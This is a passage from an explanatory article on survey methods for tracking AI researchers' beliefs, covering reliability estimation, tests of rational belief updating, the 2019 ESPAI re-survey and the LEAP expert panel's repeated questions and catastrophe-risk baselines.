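So 28% of the variation in answers is noise. The stability from one wave to the next is 0.6 ÷ 0.72, or 0.83, so beliefs changed but people mostly kept their order relative to one another. Noise has a larger effect on gross change. In this example, it makes up about 70% of the variation in people's changes between two neighbouring waves, because each change contains the error from two answers, while subtracting one answer from the other removes most of the real differences between people. An analyst who treated every individual revision as a real change in belief would mostly be describing error.

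The method sometimes shows that a low correlation between two rounds of answers reflects real change, not an unreliable questionnaire. Valera applied it to 74 adults who took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, just after it, and six months later. The first two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.59, but Heise's formula put the test's reliability at 0.98. The correlation was low because some people had learned more than others.

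Heise needed several assumptions to get there:

- Reliability is the same in every wave.
- A person's errors are unrelated to their true belief and to their errors in other waves.
- True beliefs in the third wave depend on those in the second, with no further pull from the first. Statisticians call this a *Markov* process.

The first assumption is the easiest to relax. Wiley and Wiley proposed in 1970 to hold the amount of error constant instead, which lets reliability rise or fall as people's true beliefs spread out or bunch together. Analysts then have to use variances and covariances rather than correlations alone.

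Petersen (2024) points out in *Reliability* that the second assumption is often false. A person who shades an answer to look respectable in one wave will probably do it again in the next, and these repeated errors look just like a steady belief. People may also remember their last answer and stay close to it, which raises the correlations between neighbouring waves. In the example, raising both of those correlations from 0.6 to 0.65 while leaving the third correlation at 0.5 increases the estimated reliability from 0.72 to 0.85.

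For beliefs about AI, the Markov assumption is the most worrying one. If an alarming incident raises someone's estimate from 5% to 20%, and a year later it has drifted back to 5%, both changes are real. But the first and third answers agree better than a Markov process allows, so the formula counts the temporary change as error. Real changes in employment seem to have lowered reliability estimates in the General Social Survey in a similar way. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) found that unemployment, hours worked and weeks worked had lower estimated reliability than most work-related questions, and attributed this to the recession.

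Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* gives a further reason for caution. It compares two accounts of how people change, using 183 questions from the same survey. In one, people actively update their beliefs, and in the other, they keep dispositions that settled early in life. The results were complicated but favoured settled dispositions. If people mostly move around a personal baseline and return to it, their first-wave answers still help predict their third-wave answers. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI researchers, whose subject changes much faster than most Americans' views on religion.

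*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) used real and simulated data to show that even minor departures from the Markov assumption can badly bias reliability estimates, and that the estimates can vary enormously from sample to sample, particularly when beliefs are not very stable. In the worked example, with 200 people, the first-to-third correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. Moving that correlation one standard error either way, to 0.45 or 0.55, would change the reliability estimate to 0.80 or 0.65. When Valera tried the method on an attitude scale with 30 school pupils, one of the stability estimates came out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The method is close to useless for a subgroup of a few dozen experts.

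Still, a rough estimate of reliability is much better than none. Of the 293 General Social Survey questions that Hout and Hastings examined, 21% had reliability above 0.85 and another 24% were between 0.70 and 0.85. Factual questions were generally more reliable than subjective ones, and most of the 15 questions below 0.40 were about racial stereotypes and discrimination. A question's format may also affect its reliability. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick studied 96 attitude questions from five three-wave surveys and found that those with more answer options tended to be more reliable. This modestly supports asking experts for a number instead of offering them "low", "medium" and "high".

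### Are people changing their minds too much?

After estimating roughly how much of the movement in beliefs is real, an analyst can ask whether that movement is reasonable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to test this from a series of beliefs, without knowing the right answer or what evidence people saw.

They start from a property of any *Bayesian*, a person who revises beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. A Bayesian's belief today is the average of the beliefs she might hold tomorrow. If she expected to be more worried next month, she ought to be more worried already. It follows that she should change her mind a lot only if, on average, she is becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin measure the two sides like this, with p for the probability before a revision and q for the probability after it:

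movement = (q − p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p).

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Over several revisions, movement is the sum of the squared changes, and the reduction in uncertainty is the starting value minus the final one. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision,

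movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q),

and because q equals p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

If an expert goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50%, her movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Her uncertainty, p(1 − p), starts at 0.25, falls to 0.16 and returns to 0.25, so the net reduction is zero. By this measure she has learned nothing, and all 0.18 of the movement is excess.

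That doesn't make her irrational. Suppose she starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and gets two independent reports, each of which is right 80% of the time. If she updates as a Bayesian, the first report moves her to 80% (or 20%). If the second agrees with it, she moves to 94% (or 6%). If it disagrees, she returns to 50%.

| Second report | Probability | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
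|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 68% | 0.110 | 0.195 | −0.085 |
| Disagrees with the first | 32% | 0.180 | 0 | +0.180 |
| Average | | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0 |

A perfect reasoner would follow the suspicious-looking path about a third of the time. The equality holds only on average across all the paths she might have taken, so any single path may violate it.

A single expert's estimates can move so much that a Bayesian would be unlikely to produce them. In the 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% will have total movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Our expert would need about 15 swings between 50% and 80% to reach even the lower figure. Low movement in a single path, however, never rules out a Bayesian. A Bayesian waiting for a disaster that doesn't come may lower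 her estimate slightly every month for years, with almost no total movement.

The test therefore pools many revisions by many people and checks whether the average excess is zero. Overreacting to news or neglecting one's earlier beliefs pushes the average above zero, while underreaction and confirmation bias generally push it below. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made nearly 600,000 forecasts on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Forecasters with excess movement in the first half of a year tended to show it in the second half too, which suggests that the tendency is a personal trait. The correlation was 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average.

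Noise biases the test because random errors count as movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for someone with a belief of 50%, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to explain their result, which they thought implausible. Rounding had little effect in their simulations.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If that holds for AI researchers, they would revise their beliefs too much after a steady stream of minor benchmark results and too little after a real breakthrough.

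The test would be harder to run on a panel about AI catastrophe than on elections. Most answers are low probabilities, for which the excess depends almost entirely on whether the forecast rises or falls. A rise from 5% to 10% scores +0.045 and a fall from 5% to zero scores −0.045. The panel will fail the test if most members revise upwards, which is what sensible people would do if the news were alarming. Since members read much the same news, 500 of them moving together is closer to one observation than to 500. Small revisions are a further problem, because Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test on less than 3 units of total movement. A rise from 5% to 10% contributes 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such revisions.

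Changes in forecast dates are harder to judge than changes in probabilities because dates have no fixed range like 0% to 100% to show what counts as a big move. Someone who shifts their expected date for HLMI from 2060 to 2040 and back may be behaving rationally if they think it could also be centuries away. To judge this, the analyst needs to know how wide a range of dates the forecaster had in mind each time.

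## What happened when AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked again?

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and five colleagues asked all 352 people who had answered the first ESPAI survey to make their forecasts again. Zhang and Dafoe had both worked on that survey, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The team published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously asked the same people to forecast AI progress a second time.

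When the survey team contacted the 2016 respondents again, 84 replied, a rate of 24%. After exclusions, the team could match 49 people, about one in seven of the original respondents, to their 2016 answers. It also surveyed a new sample, writing to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of NeurIPS and ICML. Of these, 524 replied, and 296 remained after the team removed people who skipped the forecasting questions or gave unusable answers. The study therefore ran a panel and a repeated cross-section over the same three years, and the two gave different results.

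| Chance of HLMI | All respondents, 2016 | New sample, 2019 | The 49, in 2016 | The 49, in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% | 2058 | 2060 | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% | 2106 | 2107 | 2105 | 2134 |

In the samples of different people, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by two years. Among the 49 researchers who answered both times, it moved 14 years later, from 46 years after their first answer to 57 years after their second. They had started out fairly typical of the 2016 respondents, with a date only four years later than the whole group's.

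### One curve from many forecasts

The 2016 figure in this table is 2058, rather than the 2061 that the ESPAI team published, because Zhang and colleagues combined the same forecasts differently. The ESPAI team averaged the respondents' gamma curves, each defined by a shape and a scale. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve from the median shape and the median scale.

The new curve may not belong to anyone. Suppose three researchers have these curves:

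| | Shape | Scale | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 1 | 60 | 42 |
| Researcher B | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Researcher C | 4 | 20 | 73 |
| Curve from the two medians | 2 | 20 | 34 |

The group curve has B's shape and C's scale, and it reaches 50% after 34 years. Averaging the three curves would give about 38 years, and the middle researcher's answer is 42 years.

Zhang and colleagues chose their method partly because outliers affect it less, and their data included extreme ones. In 2016, 27 of the 49 had estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 90%. Their median answer was 97 years, and the mean was more than 11,000. Because the chosen method departed from the team's pre-registered plan, they also ran the planned one, and the two gave almost the same 50% date for the new sample.

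The methods of combining forecasts can give very different dates when the group is very small. The survey also asked about narrower milestones, including sorting images of unfamiliar objects into new classes. Only two of the returning participants forecast that milestone in both years. Taking the medians of their curve parameters moved their joint date from 2038 to 2405, while averaging their curves left it at 2033.

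### Could chance explain the 14 years?

To answer this, the team used *randomization tests*. If nobody's views had changed, the labels "2016" and "2019" on the answers would be interchangeable. A computer can therefore shuffle the labels thousands of times, each time rebuilding the two group curves and measuring the distance between them. In a panel, the natural way to shuffle is to toss a coin for each person and swap their two sets of answers if it lands heads. The p-value is the share of shuffles that put the curves at least as far apart as the real labels do.

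Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the group's 2016 and 2019 forecasts in two ways. The Wasserstein metric is the area between the two curves, here from 2019 to 2080. For the 49 respondents it was 6.5, or an average gap of about 11 percentage points over those 61 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the widest gap between the curves, which was 19 points, in about 2075. In the 2016 survey the group gave HLMI a 67.5% chance of arriving by then, and in the 2019 survey a 48.8% chance.

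The p-values were 0.10 and 0.11, so if the 49 panel members had not changed their minds, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. The usual cut-off is one in twenty, and the team reported that the shift was not significant. The team also described forecasts as stable, which is reasonable for the new sample, where the area was 1.8 and the p-value 0.60, but poorly supported for the panel. With only 49 people, the estimates are imprecise, and the results are compatible with both no change and a delay of well over a decade.

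The 14-year shift looks odder when the 49 researchers are split by the kind of question they answered. In both years, 27 gave the number of years until HLMI reached a fixed probability, and the other 22 gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years.

| Question | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
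| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The 27 barely changed their answers, and their median date for a 50% chance moved earlier, from 2063 to 2059. The 22 cut their probabilities by half or more. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first survey and by 2039 in the second, so anyone whose view was unchanged should have given a slightly higher probability the second time.

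Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups separately with a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and here allows for each person having given three answers. The p-value was 0.86 for the group of 27 and 0.026 for the group of 22. Running two tests raises the chance of a false positive, and a common correction is to halve the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.025, which the result for the group of 22 narrowly misses.

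It is hard to see why only researchers who answered in probabilities should have become more sceptical. Perhaps that format brings out doubt more readily, or a few of the 22 happened to feel more pessimistic or less impressed by machines in 2019. Either way, the panel's 14-year shift comes largely from those 22 people.

The published tables also omit how many of the 49 researchers moved their dates earlier and how many moved them later, which only a panel can measure. The tables give medians and means for each year, but gross change among these researchers remains unknown, even though the team had the data to calculate it.

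### Why the panel and the new sample disagreed

Chance is the simplest explanation for this gap too. The two shifts differ by 12 years. That difference is subject to sampling error from both comparisons, and chance could plausibly have produced one as large as 14 years.

The mix of people who replied probably matters less than it first appears. Of those who answered the second time, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer. Researchers educated in Asia had given earlier dates in 2016, which may help explain why the 49 people with matched answers started with a forecast four years later than the whole group's. It cannot explain why their forecast then changed, because the same 49 people answered both times. Non-response would make the measured change misleading only if these 49 had changed their minds differently from the 303 without matched answers.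 In a regression, no demographic variable significantly predicted who replied, but this does not show how the others' opinions changed.

Wording is a more serious problem, and it affects the new sample more than the panel. The 49 panel members saw the 2016 definition again, which covers every task. The new sample forecast "human-level" intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition is easier to meet, so it should produce earlier dates. If researchers in general had become more sceptical since 2016, the new definition could have hidden the shift.

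The new definition also left out the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that omission should produce later dates. I expect the lower bar to matter more, but no experiment has compared the two effects. The team could have tested this by giving a random half of the new sample the old definition, as AI Impacts later did when it updated its question about safety research.

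The new sample also included newcomers to the field, who may have expected HLMI sooner. In 2019 the new sample's forecast was 2060, 16 years earlier than the panel's forecast of 2076. But the two groups also answered questions with different definitions of HLMI, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from who was asked and how much from the definition.

The milestone forecasts show a similar split. The new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, including writing a *New York Times* bestseller, which they expected about 25 years earlier. The returning participants expected eight sooner and ten later. Respondents in 2016 forecast when a milestone would be feasible, and those in 2019 forecast when someone would achieve it and make it public, which is harder. Earlier dates are therefore convincing evidence of greater optimism about progress, while later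 ones might reflect only the new wording. Only 41 returning participants gave usable milestone forecasts, with one to ten people per milestone, and a test across all milestones found no significant change (p = 0.68).

### Views on whether HLMI would be good or bad

The matched evidence on risk is more limited. *Forecasting AI Progress* has no matched figure for the "extremely bad" outcome alone, but its supplement compares the answers of 68 people who divided 100% among the five outcomes in both years. The team scored the outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and calculated each person's expected score.

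The average for these 68 returning participants was 0.48 in 2016, roughly halfway between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". By 2019 it had fallen by 0.006, with a standard error of 0.09. In the full samples, the average rose by 0.09 (p = 0.08). If that rise was real, it would have to come from newcomers or the new definition rather than the returning participants. Newcomers or the new definition may also explain why the median for "extremely bad" was lower in 2019.

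However, a person's score can stay the same even if their fear of catastrophe changes. They could move five percentage points from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", raising the score by 0.05, and another five from "extremely good" to "on balance good", lowering it by 0.05. The probability they give to catastrophe would have fallen, perhaps from 5% to zero, with no change in their score.

### The matched panel of 2022

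In summer 2022, AI Impacts contacted a new sample and everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys. Each 2016 participant had answered a random subset of the questions. If AI Impacts had drawn new random subsets, many of these participants would have had few answers to compare. It therefore gave returning participants the questions they had seen before, along with some from the 2019 survey, which made their questionnaires slightly longer than other participants'.

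This could have been a much better panel than the first. As many as 876 people may have qualified, 352 from 2016 and 524 from the 2019 sample. If 24% had replied and the same proportion of replies had been usable as in 2019, there would have been about 120 matched respondents. Separating real change from error requires three answers from the same person, and at that response rate only about a dozen of the original 49 would have given a third.

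AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey, last updated in May 2023, describes the matched panel but doesn't report its results or size. All of the page's comparisons with 2016 are between the full samples. It links to an anonymised dataset, but outsiders could use this for a matched analysis only if it contains a code linking each person's answers across surveys.

Even a complete analysis would have missed the most interesting period, because the survey closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before the release of ChatGPT. The 13-year shift toward an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came in the following wave.

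### No planned panel for the largest shift

Grace and colleagues do not mention recontacting earlier respondents when they describe recruitment for the 2023 wave. The December 2024 wave also went to recent authors, so the published shifts in predicted HLMI dates since 2022 are differences between one year's authors and another's.

Because many researchers publish every year, some will have answered more than one wave by chance, but probably too few to be useful. If half of the 738 respondents from 2022 published again that year, and 15% of those replied, about 55 people took part in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Only 62% of the 2023 respondents have usable answers on HLMI, which reduces the 55 to about 34. Half of those would have received the question in the other format, leaving at most 17 people whose answers can be compared.

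We can still roughly estimate how much turnover could have changed the forecast in the 14 months between the two surveys. If 30% of the 2023 respondents were new to the field, and everyone else still held the 2022 group's view, assumed here to be a 40% chance of HLMI by 2047, the newcomers would have had to average 73% to bring the pooled figure to 50%. People who entered the field only a year or so apart seem unlikely to differ that much, so many researchers presumably did change their minds about the date.

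The mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9% between the two waves, while the median stayed at 5%. With 30% newcomers and no change among the rest, the mean would have been 9.8% even if every newcomer had answered zero. Unless a different kind of researcher replied in 2023, some researchers must have lowered their estimates, but we can't tell from the samples whether they had been the most worried or only mildly concerned.

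## What has the standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters found so far?

By July 2026, LEAP had completed ten waves but had reported only one question that it had asked twice. That question was about how much AI will matter by 2040, not how dangerous it will be, so the reported results don't yet show whether LEAP's members have become more afraid of a catastrophe. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) will keep questioning the panel for three years, so LEAP should record the next large shift in expert forecasts. No panel recorded the largest shift so far, because nobody had arranged to go back to the researchers surveyed in 2022.

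### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts and reports on its first three waves. ESPAI's organisers write to everyone who published at certain venues, whereas FRI picked people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

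LEAP is a monthly survey, and its April, May and June 2026 waves opened about four weeks apart. Most waves have a single theme, such as robotics, the economy or AI research. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

For most quantities, FRI asks each person for 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, which are the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median 50th percentile forecast was 18% and their median 25th percentile forecast was 9%. Other questions ask for the probability of an event, or for the probabilities of several outcomes, which must add up to 100%.

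These ranges show how unsure each forecaster was before a revision, which ESPAI's headline dates do not. They also let Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's central forecasts.

Across LEAP's early questions, uncertainty within each forecaster accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert's forecast centres on 10 and another's on 20, each with a standard deviation of 5. The average of their own variances is 25 and the variance of the two centres is also 25, so uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total. If both experts later narrowed their standard deviations to 2 without moving their centres, the total would fall from 50 to 29, but the group's median would not change.

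Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. All the groups together wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The experts averaged 92 words per explanation, and superforecasters tended to write more. When a panelist's forecast changes, an analyst can compare their two explanations to see whether they gave a new reason or the change looks like a mistake.

FRI offers prizes for accuracy and planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year. It can easily award prizes for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but not for forecasts of events in 2100 or of vague outcomes like "rapid progress", which no official figure measures. For some of the vague questions, FRI asks what LEAP members will say at a future date, so that the answers in a later wave can be used to score the forecasts.

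The early waves mostly established baseline forecasts. Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, and superforecasters expected slightly slower progress than the experts. Most of the panel rejected the view of some AI company leaders that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers, which helps with tracking because a change in the mix of professions shouldn't move the average much.

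### The first repeated question

In Wave 8, fielded from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 that it had first asked about nine months earlier. The question uses forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, level 8 of the century, level 9 of the millennium and level 10 of the epoch.

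Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. These are the mean expected levels, with the public for comparison:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this, because it affects groups chosen for their extreme answers, and FRI chose the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects.

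FRI also reported each person's *modal* answer, the level they rated most probable. Among matched experts, the share whose modal answer was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common modal answer was "technology of the decade" (38%) in the first wave and "technology of the century" (43%) in Wave 8.

These shifts look more dramatic than the change in the means, partly because a very small revision can change a person's modal answer. Someone who gives 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 would change from a "decade" person to a "century" person by moving one percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

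Much of the experts' 0.20 rise in expected level probably came from lower down the scale, as they gave less weight to AI turning out to be a technology of the decade or something smaller. The expected level equals the probability of reaching at least level 1, plus the probability of reaching at least level 2, and so on up to level 10. The average expert gave level 9 or higher a 32% chance in the first wave and a 35% chance in Wave 8 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10), which adds only 0.03 to the expected level. Even if nobody had given level 10 any chance in 2025, its rise to 11% would add another 0.11, so the top two levels could account for no more than 0.14 of the total rise. This sum is approximate because the 32% and 35% cover everyone who answered each wave, not only the matched experts.

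### How much of the movement could be noise?

Of the 264 matched participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) moved up by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) moved down by more than one level.

About a quarter of the panel gave substantially different answers after nine months, but random variation could account for all of these large changes. If individual changes follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.89 levels, 26% of people will land more than one level from where they started. Each person's change contains the error from two answers, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels in each answer would be enough to produce this spread, since √(0.63² + 0.63²) is 0.89.

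That is a fairly large error. To move an expected level by 0.63, a panelist has to shift 63 points of probability up by one level, or 21 points up by three. A careful panelist would rarely do that by accident, but a hurried one filling in ten boxes might. The large moves are probably a mix of error and real change, and separating them requires asking the same question a third time.

Of the 69 people who moved a long way, 40 moved up and 29 moved down, which is also weak evidence. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five.

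The means are better evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier, the experts' mean rose by about three standard errors. If 64 of the 264 were superforecasters and their changes had a standard deviation of 0.89, the standard error of their mean change would be 0.11, and their mean would have risen by about 3.5 standard errors. The public's small rise also makes it less likely that the increase came only from seeing the question a second time, although the public may respond to repetition differently from experts.

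The individual changes don't fit the simplest explanation, in which everyone shifted upward by the same amount, plus or minus random error. The mean change for the two groups combined must lie between 0.20 and 0.39. If the mean were 0.25 and the changes followed a bell curve, with 26% of people moving more than one level, about 19% would have risen that far and 7% would have fallen that far. The reported figures were 15% and 11%. Either many people made small upward revisions while the large changes nearly balanced, or a few very large rises pulled the mean up. The median individual change would help distinguish these possibilities, but FRI's summary gives only the means and the three percentages.

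### Impact is not a timeline or a risk

FRI titled its post on Wave 8 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the repeated question was about a fixed year, 2040, and the wave's main question about timelines was new. In the new question, FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

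The median expert gave an 80% probability. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. There are no earlier answers to compare these with, so they cannot show whether views have changed.

When FRI repeats the question, it will have to track both the probability of AGI this century and the conditional date. The 2050 date assumes that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 80% × 50%, or 40%, by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. If some doubters come to think that AGI will probably arrive in the 2080s, their probability of AGI this century will rise, but their conditional date may get later. A headline that quoted only the date would then make them seem more sceptical.

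A higher impact rating, such as a move from level 8 to level 9, also doesn't show whether a panelist expects the impact to be good. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. In the following waves, the median expert thought that rapid progress would bring both a much higher risk of mass death and longer lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave, reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress, ten years more than with slow progress.

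### Checking the panel's early forecasts

LEAP's short-range questions help somewhat in judging whether an upward revision was sensible. At the start of Wave 8, the best AI system could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, the research organisation METR added a new Anthropic model to its results at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that experts expected over eight months had appeared before the survey closed. Panelists who replied in the last few days could therefore have had better information than those who replied in April.

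Todd (2026), who joined the panel in August 2025, compares forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. By Todd's figures, it scored 94% by September 2026. Todd himself had forecast 97% for 2030, but only 32% by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

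Todd is one panelist grading his own work, and several of these questions remain open. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. If benchmark results have far exceeded expectations but effects on the wider economy have not, a modest rise in expected impact seems reasonable.

A panel can also collect explanations, such as his account of his own mistakes. Early in 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts fell between that trend and the slower one before it. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although the two are equal steps when progress is steady on a log scale. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

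The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe. It described this plan around the time of the fourth wave, the subject of its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. If the same people do well year after year, their estimates of catastrophic risk might deserve more weight, but one or two years may not be enough to find them. When progress beats expectations across the board, the people who expected the most from AI will score well on benchmarks, revenue and task length at once. Because those successes come from a single fast period, together they are not much stronger evidence of skill than one success. Being right about software tasks is also limited evidence of good judgement about extinction.

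### A baseline for catastrophe

FRI put its most direct questions about danger in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause one, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median expert answers:

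| AI-caused catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

FRI summarised the gap as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, such as how hard companies and governments were competing. FRI says only that its scenarios partially identify the extra risk.

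Panelists also estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, including war and disease. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100. FRI divided each expert's AI figure by their figure for all causes. The median share attributed to AI was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The experts' written reasons suggest that future forecasts could be hard to compare with current ones. Those who attributed a high share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If more panelists adopt this view, the forecast for AI-caused catastrophe will rise even if nobody expects more deaths. Panelists would be interpreting "caused by AI" more broadly, even if FRI kept the wording fixed. Repeating the question about catastrophe from all causes alongside the AI question would help, since attributing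 more disasters to AI doesn't change the total.

The five-year window matters as well. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity gradually over several decades would fall outside the definition.

FRI does not appear to have repeated any of these questions by October 2026. The tenth wave, in June and July, was about AI's benefits, and FRI reported no repeated questions from it. The table therefore gives a baseline for experts' views of catastrophic risk but can't yet show a trend.

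A less extreme question will probably provide the first real check on the panel's forecasts. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035, which implies very roughly a 31% chance by that year.

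Even when a forecasting question is concrete, it can be hard to judge whether the event has happened. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI decided that this did not count, because the models were already public.

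The conditional figures also leave out how likely each scenario is, and overall risk can change for that reason alone. Take an imaginary expert who puts the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress, 5% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress, and who gives the scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. Her overall risk is

0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.1%.

A year later, she thinks the probabilities of the three scenarios are 10%, 40% and 50%. Her estimate of the overall risk is now 7.2%, though she would give FRI the same answers about slow and rapid progress as before. To track a change like hers, FRI needs to ask repeatedly how likely each scenario is.

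### The dispute over the progress scenarios

FRI already seemed to have such a question. In the first wave, the average expert's answers were 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 and 28% for "slow", leaving 49% for "moderate". Murphy and colleagues' report and FRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum both presented these figures as the chance of each scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard quoted FRI's question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The answers are forecasts of how a vote will split. A panelist who is certain that 23% of members will vote "rapid" would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid".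 Yet the first panelist sees no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid".

In general, let p be the probability that progress is rapid, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and b the share who would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share of votes is

answer = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

so the probability is

p = (answer − b) ÷ (a − b).

An answer of 23% can therefore stand for quite different beliefs:

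| Would vote "rapid" if progress is rapid | Would vote "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

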